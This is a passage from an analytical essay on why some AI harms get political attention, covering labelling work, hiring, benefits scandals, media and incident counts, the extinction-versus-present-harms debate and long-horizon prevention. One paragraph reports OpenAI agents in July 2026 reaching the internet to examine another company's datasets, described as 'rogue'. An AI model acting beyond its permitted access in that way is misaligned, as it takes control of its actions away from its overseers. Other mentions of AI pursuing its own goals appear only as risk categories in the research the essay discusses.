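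Lobbying only partly explains the retreat. A court had blocked the original law, and the labour and consumer coalition that had fought for regulation called the replacement a good first step. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun that "Everybody lost and everybody won". Representative Javier Mabrey voted yes but said the bill did "nowhere near enough", and he wants people who believe software has wronged them to be able to sue.

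### The people who label the data

AI developers need people to sort and label the examples their systems learn from. Some of this work involves reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that a model can learn to recognise such material. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax for this kind of labelling. Several workers described lasting distress.

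The workers' injuries are serious and visible, and their employer is known, but they lack influence where the decisions are made. American legislators lose no votes when labellers in Nairobi have nightmares. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers only people working inside the EU. Kenya's government could act, but it wants the jobs, and in 2024 it backed a bill to protect foreign client companies from lawsuits by outsourced workers. Gary's leaders were in a similar position with U.S. Steel, except that a data company can move to another country in weeks.

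Even so, more than 150 moderators and data workers voted in Nairobi in 2023 to form a union. The union can campaign and bargain, but a client company that dislikes the result can switch contractors. Consumers in rich countries might strengthen the workers' cause, as they have with clothing factories, but a chatbot has no label showing who trained it.

### Jobs that nobody advertised

The largest diffuse harm that AI may be causing in the United States is a lack of hiring. The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers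 say employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

The 1.5 million is the gap between the projected total and the actual one, about 4.5 percent of the projection, and doesn't identify particular people. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of it. Their evidence on new workers bears more directly on AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This suggests that AI may have reduced entry-level hiring, but those industries may also have over-hired the most during the pandemic.

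A dismissed worker has a letter, a date and often colleagues in the same position. Federal law requires large American employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and since March 2025 New York State has asked on its notice form whether automation was a cause. But employers don't have to disclose jobs they decide not to create. A graduate who sends out two hundred applications can't know whether she is one of the 1.5 million, and no company has done anything to her in particular.

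Surveys can miss the problem for the same reason. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in which about 3 percent of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Someone no employer hired would correctly answer no.

AI may be holding down pay in a similarly invisible way. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared occupations that use AI heavily with those that use it less. It found no detectable effect on employment but slower growth in real wages after 2023, costing 5.8 million workers about $28 billion a year, or around $4,800 each. That is a large loss, but people seldom know what raise they would otherwise have got. The employment finding is also a reason to be cautious about blaming AI for the missing jobs.

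Politicians may not need to know what caused a harm before they respond to it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Such a programme would help an unemployed graduate whether AI or interest rates had kept her out of work, just as trading pauses work whatever causes a crash. But without a culprit, its supporters would have to find other ways to persuade voters to pay for it.

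### Two benefits scandals

The Dutch and Australian governments both used automation to accuse people on benefits of owing money, and did so for years before the practice became a national scandal. Individual losses were large, so these aren't pure cases of diffuse harm. The harm stayed out of politics for that long even though victims received official letters stating how much they allegedly owed.

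The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance, and could demand a whole year's allowance back over a mistake such as a missing signature or a fee the parent hadn't fully paid. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Parents objected one at a time, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment.

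Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used arithmetic and no AI. From 2015 the government took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax office records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between January and June, lost her job, and claimed benefits from July. Averaging would credit her with A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had earned nothing, and the government would demand some of her benefits back. She had to find old payslips to disprove the debt. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in false debts from over 400,000 people.

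In both countries people tended to assume they had made a mistake or been unlucky, and some were ashamed to mention an accusation of cheating. Officials also contributed to the silence. Australian government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need new legislation. From 2017 tribunal members began ruling against the method, but the government didn't appeal. The tribunal's lower-level decisions were private, so other recipients never heard about them. This is close to a nondecision, since the government avoided a public ruling that would have settled the question for everyone.

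The harm came to public attention after someone connected the individual cases. Eva González Pérez, a Dutch lawyer, saw hundreds of parents who used her husband's childminding agency lose their allowance at about the same time, and kept pressing their case. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. The journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then spent years extracting documents. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

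Australian volunteers set up a website, Not My Debt, where recipients could post their stories and learn that others had received the same letter. Legal aid lawyers found a recipient, Deanna Amato, whose case the government couldn't easily suppress, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. A class action settlement followed. Labor promised a royal commission and set one up after winning the 2022 election. The commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism".

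Once people had compared their letters, each scandal had nearly every feature of a legible harm, including a single rule behind all the cases and a government answerable to a parliament, an ombudsman and the courts. The job applicant has no letter to compare. Colorado's new notices may supply one from January 2027, but a private vendor doesn't answer to a parliament that can demand its files. Volunteers could still build something like Not My Debt for hiring software, and the notices would make that easier.

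### When a harm is small or unproven

Defenders of light regulation can reply that some diffuse harms go unregulated because they don't deserve regulation. A law burdens everyone it covers, legislators' time is limited, and a long enough list of tiny injuries can make any technology look dangerous. The experiments on social media feeds are a good reason for caution, because they found much smaller effects than the public alarm had suggested.

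Losses that are small for each person can add up to a serious wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too slight to feel. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concluded that each acts wrongly because of what they do together. Employers who share a faulty screening tool are far less wicked, but they have a similar excuse, that none of them alone does anyone noticeable harm. The remedy needn't be expensive, since one audit of the vendor's software could serve all 5,000 employers.

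Whether a harm has been proven depends partly on who has had the chance to test for it. Economists with detailed records have studied mortgage lending and found a gap. Labour researchers have studied white-collar hiring but can't yet separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, so caution about the cause is reasonable. Outsiders have never had the records for most hiring software, so lawmakers can conclude very little from the lack of proof.

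The US Chamber of Commerce also asked Colorado to publish an estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. That is a fair request, but legislators would also need an estimate of the harm to compare it with. The impact assessments required by the 2024 law could have provided part of that estimate. The 2026 law requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, but notices sent to applicants may contain little information about who got interviews.

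## Attention: what counts of news, incidents and policy papers show

A serious, well-documented harm can still get no response because the people who could act on it are busy with something else. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, describes how problems compete for attention in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislative committee has only so many hearing days. Most people also have only so much concern left over for strangers.

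Hilgartner and Bosk argued that the size of a harm does little to determine which problems get public attention. Problems get more attention when they are dramatic, new, or a good fit with what powerful groups already want. A problem that people describe in the same way for too long becomes boring and is replaced by a newer one. Arenas such as the press and legislatures also influence one another, since reporters cover hearings and legislators read newspapers, so a few problems end up dominating most arenas.

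A politically legible harm has a victim and a culprit, which makes for a better story and gives it an advantage in getting attention. But the total attention available can also grow. Many American states have set up committees to study AI, giving people a new place to raise any AI harm. Concern about two different harms may help get such a committee created, and the two may then compete for space in its report.

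### What the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured which AI risks get into the news. They searched a database of world news for English-language articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, and kept those from national outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking site had rated. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could get the text of only 42,853 articles from 27 countries, about a quarter of what they had found. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 articles as reporting a harm or risk from AI and sorted those harms and risks into categories. An article can count in more than one row of the table.

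| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception in elections | 50.6 |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9 |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2 |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment | 8.3 |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2 |
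| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions | 1.9 |

Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles against 6.8) and environmental risk less often (0.7 percent against 2.4). A second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, compared six countries and looked more closely at the United States. Right-leaning American outlets reported most on criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones reported most on economic and environmental harm. Their readers may therefore agree that AI is dangerous but want different laws.

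The categories are rough. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on a sample of 1,060 harms, the model scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and wrong ones. They kept the six categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases and dropped six others, including concentration of power, so the ranking doesn't show how much the press covered that subject.

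The table is also a poor guide to what happened next. Existential risk got almost four times as many articles as environmental risk, yet two years later data centres were the issue that reached the ballot. The sample ended in October 2024, before most of the fight over data centres, and left out local newspapers, which cover zoning meetings. Local campaigns can also succeed without national coverage.

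### Counting incidents

Some organisations try to measure harm more directly by keeping lists of AI incidents. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested whether the two best-known lists could guide policy on work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to group news reports into incidents and label them. The other list, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from the public, but it too relies heavily on the press.

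In August 2024 Ledford searched the OECD monitor for US incidents since January 2023 that affected workers and found 600, based on 6,744 news reports. The monitor classed 35 percent of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all its incidents. The share was 70 percent in arts and entertainment, where film and television workers had gone on strike partly over AI. Ledford warns that heavy coverage of such disputes may make an industry look more exposed than it is.

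The AI Incident Database had no label for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace" and read the results. Only 57 incidents were about AI harming people at work. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, but 22 were about something else. Relevant incidents could also be hard to recognise because reporters described them differently. When Amazon's experimental hiring tool marked down women, some reports blamed sexist data and others described the algorithm as better than human judgment. Ledford concluded that neither the database nor the other list Ledford examined was detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on workers.

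The larger problem is that trackers built from news reports leave out harms the news doesn't cover. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 cases each of two kinds of harm. If reporters hear about one case in 50 of the first kind and one in 1,000 of the second, a tracker will list 20 incidents of the first and one of the second. A legislator reading the list would think the first harm was 20 times as common. Reporters are more likely to hear about a harm if the victim knows about it, if it happened on a particular day and if there is a company to name. These are largely the features that make a harm politically legible, so incident counts partly measure how legible harms are. They leave out the job applicant whom software keeps ranking last and the jobs that employers never advertised.

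A rising count is just as ambiguous, because it can reflect more harm or more reporters covering AI. The trackers are still good evidence that a kind of harm has happened at least once. Their designers drew partly on aviation, where NASA runs a system that lets pilots and others confidentially report mistakes, including near misses that never reach the news. To capture similar AI incidents, a tracker would need reports from the people who run the systems.

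### What governments write down

Official papers show which risks reached the people who advise on laws. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up AI committees and that 18 of these had published reports. It compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents, mostly academic. The table gives the percentage of documents that mention each risk.

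| Risk | Repository documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63 | 61 |
| False or misleading information | 37 | 44 |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17 | 50 |
| Lack of transparency | 33 | 50 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 16 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41 | 16 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57 | 16 |
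| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48 | 0 |

The topic in the last row is the closest to alignment risk. If each report independently had a 48 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance that all 18 would leave it out would be less than one in 100,000. The smaller gaps mean little, because a single report accounts for more than five percentage points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The repository consists of documents chosen because they list risks, whereas some committee reports are only five pages long and many are mainly about how the state could use AI. These differences would explain lower figures for the committees throughout, but not why the committees wrote more often than the academics about unequal performance and transparency. Committees may have thought that runaway AI was a matter for the federal government, not believed in it, or never heard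 about it from a witness. The reports don't show which explanation is right. They do show that in New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

African governments show a similar pattern. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews the national AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from 2023 to 2026. All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on economic development, and six put a low emphasis on safety. When governments discussed risk, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, which include concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

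One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments short of money for schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and surveillance are already harming Africans. This argument is weaker for misaligned AI, because a country that builds no advanced models can do little about it alone. They also suggest that near-term risks fit existing regulation, have identifiable victims and create political pressure at home. Deepfakes often target politicians themselves, which probably makes politicians more likely to act on them.

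Iluobe and Selvan graded the documents by reading them, and they don't report how closely another reader's grades would match. A written strategy may also promise more than a government intends. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but public statements by the country's leaders scored low.

### Which frames reach Congress

Once a subject is on the agenda, lawmakers can still describe it in different ways. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages on AI from members of the 115th and 116th US Congresses (2017 to the start of 2021). Schiff used text analysis to detect economic, geopolitical and ethical frames, then used statistical models to test whether changes in the public's messages came before changes in what members of Congress wrote.

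Congress's attention to AI in general followed the public's. But public discussion influenced how members framed AI only when it was about the economy, not ethics. That fits the later campaigns over surveillance pricing and data centres, which both stressed household costs.

The parents who campaigned over chatbots made a moral argument and still won laws in several states, years after Schiff's data end. His result may describe a period when few voters had a personal reason to care about AI ethics. It also has the usual limits of this method, since Twitter users aren't typical citizens, a message isn't a vote, and the public may seem to lead Congress only because it reacts faster to the same news.

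How people assign blame affects which remedies they will support. The FrameWorks Institute, which tests ways of explaining social issues, used surveys, interviews and focus groups for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The report found that people tend to see technology as objective and helpful, so they blame harm on the person misusing it, a mindset it calls "bad actors, not rigged systems". Someone who thinks this way will readily support prison for a person who makes deepfakes, but may see less need to regulate the industry.

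AI professionals also struggle to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), based on interviews with 57 of them, identifies this as one of four main difficulties they face.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics replied that talk of extinction takes attention from harms that are already happening. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and responds to it. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the argument more fully in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American.

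Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse companies of publishing research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and point to the voluntary promises AI firms made to President Biden in 2023, which they call toothless. Part of their case is that language models have no understanding and can't reason, which is less plausible now than when they wrote it. Their claim about distraction doesn't depend on that, because even a real danger can take attention from other real dangers.

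In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) call the alarm about AI an inverted moral panic. Police and newspapers spread the alarm in the case Stanley Cohen studied, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the people raising it about AI include the heads and main investors of the companies that make the product, and that saying it could end civilisation advertises its power. They write that questions about data ownership, natural resources and who gets the profits are "systematically pushed to the side".

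In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet to examine datasets hosted by another company, Hugging Face. Luccioni and LaCroix use this as their best example of misplaced blame, arguing that calling the agents "rogue" made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of the machine. They are right to warn that a story about an out-of-control machine can shield the people who built it, although the same event could equally support a demand that OpenAI be held responsible.

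The paper doesn't measure the displacement, and some of its evidence points the other way. It describes opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 elections. Years of warnings about extinction didn't stop residents from organising over water and electricity. Harms that have no local residents to organise against them might still lose attention, but the paper doesn't test that.

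*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical assessment, analyses the argument that talk about existential risk distracts from present harms. According to the argument, such talk distracts through four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, public discussion framed around the future, and legislation aimed at future systems. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

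Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms, and found most of its links weak. Investment in generative AI rose sharply, but the release of ChatGPT explains that better than the warnings do. Executives had influence over policy in many industries long before AI. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They also cite steady or growing Google searches for AI ethics and continued grants to groups working on present harms.

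They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Their evidence on searches and grants is also limited, since both might have grown faster without the competition. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. That is a reason to check their argument, though most of its steps hold up.

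### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives do distract, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third experiments sampled Americans, and the second split its sample between the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in subject but not in tone.

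Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Reading headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce a difference of that size, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

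| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

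Only the fall of 0.42 supports the idea of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study, with 4,800 people, found a slight rise instead. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

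Her wording is closer to what the experiments can support. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, while the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers when rating them, since they could give every one ten out of ten. The first two studies did ask people to rank the risks, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings.

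Work on persuasion gives campaigners on extreme risk a reason to talk about present harms as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation. FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, partly because this makes people think less about an AI takeover and lets them think about bias. In its tests, the definition alone didn't convince people that AI could be biased. The definition also leaves people less prepared to understand a system that pursues goals nobody gave it.

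### Lawmakers' time

The scarcity of attention that Hilgartner and Bosk describe limits institutions more strictly than individuals. Someone can worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same evening, but a committee can't hold two hearings in the same hour, and a small staff drafting a bill on the most advanced models has less time for one on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but noting that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

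The available counts give the critics little support at the level of American states. Half of the committee reports mentioned systems that work worse for some groups, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. But distraction may happen elsewhere. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits discuss global warming and not local air pollution. Even so, a minister who spends two days at such a summit has less time for other AI harms.

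A direct test would need records of hearings, staff hours and research grants. Schiff's method could supply part of it by checking whether congressional messages about discrimination fall or rise after messages about extinction increase.

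## Long-horizon harm: why governments put off prevention

A long-horizon harm does most of its damage years after the conduct that causes it. Lawmakers tend to give such harms little time, because a committee can usually delay action for another year without anyone noticing the difference. Climate change is the standard example, since much of the carbon dioxide people release today will still be warming the planet after they are dead.

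Climate change is both long-horizon and diffuse, but a harm can be one without being the other. Asbestos disease takes decades to appear, but it damages the lungs of particular workers whom a doctor can examine. A badly built dam may stand for thirty years before it fails and floods a single valley. Surveillance pricing is diffuse but immediate, taking a little money from each of millions of shoppers on the day they shop.

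An auditor with the right records can detect a diffuse harm that is already happening. There are no records of a future harm, so legislators have to rely on a forecast, which anyone who dislikes the remedy can dispute.

### The argument for neglect

The usual argument that governments will neglect long-horizon harms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Voters reward officials for responding to a harm more than for preventing one.
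2. A future harm has no present victim to demand action.
3. The costs of prevention fall now, on organised firms that will resist them.
4. Therefore governments do less prevention than would be worth its cost.

Governments do vaccinate children and inspect bridges, so these pressures can't be overwhelming. The premises are also the kind that evidence can test.

### What voters reward

The best-known test of whether voters prefer response to prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They defined relief as money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness as money spent beforehand, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They tested whether spending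 in a county in the three years before an election predicted the vote share of the president's party. They controlled for the party's previous result there, disaster damage, national swings and lasting differences between counties, so in effect they compared each county with itself at other elections.

Federal spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also got more relief, but not significantly more preparedness spending.

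Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising disaster preparedness spending by 1 percent over two presidential terms would cost about $6.7 million and reduce damage in the next term by about $49 million, saving $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting later years, with allowances for interest and for wear on structures such as levees, brings the savings to about $15 per dollar. The estimate is rough, since their reported margin of error implies savings in a single term of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, but even the low end exceeds the cost. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if the government had already built the most urgent projects.

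The study is weaker evidence about *why* voters behave this way. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while money for clearing debris or helping local governments did not. Almost all preparedness spending pays for things that a whole community shares. Voters may therefore be rewarding personal payments rather than disaster response in general, and if so, they would ignore a shared benefit whether it arrived tomorrow or in ten years. Voters also gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests that confusion over which president to thank isn't the main problem.

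Voters may also be more sensible than the word "myopic" implies. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster can change how rational people vote because it gives them new information about the official in charge. They learn very little about that official when a levee holds. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage between 1970 and 2006, but responded far more strongly to what those officials did about it.

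Voters do sometimes pay for prevention just after a disaster. California's water department was already warning about the state's levees in January 2005, months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In 2006, the year after Katrina, California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which stood to get little of the money. Healy and Malhotra think governments may have spent too much on airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The premise about voters is therefore mostly right, except when the aim is to prevent a repeat of the last catastrophe.

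### How long concern lasts

That exception does not last long. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two questions were worded differently, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large drop.

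The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) and called it the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest fades, and the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

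Public concern about climate change followed this course at first. *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) argues that scientists' warnings drew little public attention until the American drought of 1988, and that people became less receptive as the drought eased. But public interest in climate change has revived several times since, so the cycle describes a single wave of concern better than the whole history of an issue.

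Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes a government creates during the excitement usually outlive it. This may be the most useful part of his account for long-horizon harms, since a few months of alarm can lead to decades of routine work. But some programmes don't last. In the late 1990s, the US disaster agency's Project Impact gave local communities grants to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage.

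*Governing for the Long Term* (2011), by the political scientist Alan Jacobs, uses the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to study governments that did accept costs early. A government can pay today's pensioners out of today's contributions, or it can collect more than it needs and build a fund for when there are fewer workers. Jacobs argues that politicians choose to invest when they feel safe enough from voters, when they believe the investment will pay off, and when institutions let them overcome groups that would rather pass the cost to someone else. In 1997, for example, rival parties shared the blame when Canada's federal government and most of its provinces agreed to raise pension contributions from under 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent within six years and invest the surplus.

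In Jacobs's account, officials' own beliefs matter as much as voters' impatience. A minister may decline to act on a distant harm because she doubts the forecast, or doubts that her policy will survive the next government. Demand for pensions is easy to forecast, since the workers who will retire in forty years are already alive and statisticians can count them.

### The ozone hole and global warming

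In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift upwards and destroy the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, and a powerful industry made them. The damage would be slow and invisible, and most of it lay decades ahead. Governments acted anyway, contrary to the argument for neglect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to phase them out. Global warming was a similar problem on nearly every count, but in 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining the kind of climate treaty then under negotiation.

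Ungar compared ozone depletion and global warming in 1998 and attributed the difference in public response to how easily people could understand each problem. People already had what he calls "bridging metaphors" for ozone, familiar images that carry over to an unfamiliar subject. Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* explains the main one, a protective shield like the one around the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*, which leaves the ship in danger when it fails. In 1985 scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which soon grew to the size of the United States, and people connected it with sunburn and skin cancer. Ungar calls the result a hot crisis, in which a danger feels immediate and personal. Global warming had no comparable image, and a slightly warmer average year is hard to tell from ordinary weather.

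On this account, a future harm can draw political attention without a present victim if people can easily imagine becoming one. Nobody could name a person who had developed cancer because of CFCs, but most people knew what skin cancer was.

The rival explanation is economic. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States led on ozone because the treaty was a bargain for Americans, and rejected the Kyoto climate treaty because leading studies predicted that it would cost Americans more than they would gain. The table gives the US government's 1980s estimates for ozone, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

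| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | none | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | none | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these figures the treaty would repay its cost about 170 times over, and even acting alone would have been worthwhile. But most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths as late as 2165, so the result depends on how much the government valued people not yet born. A dollar of benefit in 2100 was worth less than half a cent in 1987 at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and about 11 cents at 2 percent. Officials used a fairly low rate, and Sunstein accepts that this implies some altruism towards later generations of Americans.

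The CFC industry was also unusually easy to deal with. Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, said in 1988 that only 38 companies in the world made CFCs: "You can put them all in one room", according to a reader of Pielke's newsletter on science policy. DuPont, the largest, had a quarter of the market and had patented a way to make the leading substitute in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that a treaty offered DuPont and a few rivals new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. DuPont told senators in the 1970s that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", but in 1986 it publicly supported international limits. The costs of prevention did fall on organised firms, but some of them expected to gain from it.

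British scientists discovered the ozone hole, and the British public could have used the same metaphors. Yet the British government resisted strict controls through the 1987 negotiations. Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, was British. By 1990 the company had seen that it could sell substitutes, and Europe was pressing for a complete phase-out. This timing fits the economic explanation better than Ungar's. Pielke (2012) goes further and argues that public opinion was not an important factor in ozone policy.

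That claim seems too strong for the United States. American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half while the industry was still disputing the science, and the government banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. Those restrictions gave American producers a reason to look for substitutes. Public alarm therefore probably helped make the treaty cheap, although giving up spray cans was also a small sacrifice. Two cases can't show which advantage mattered most, because ozone had a better metaphor, fewer producers and cheaper substitutes all at once.

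### The year-2000 problem

Governments and companies also acted in time on the year-2000 problem. To save expensive memory, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and correctly get 34, but a year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Pensions, loans and maintenance schedules depended on such calculations.

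The computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning about the year 2000 computer problem in 1971, and most organisations ignored it for more than twenty years. As the date approached they spent heavily, and estimates of the worldwide cost start at around $300 billion. In 1998 the US securities regulator told listed companies to disclose how ready they were, and Congress gave some legal protection to firms that shared information about faults.

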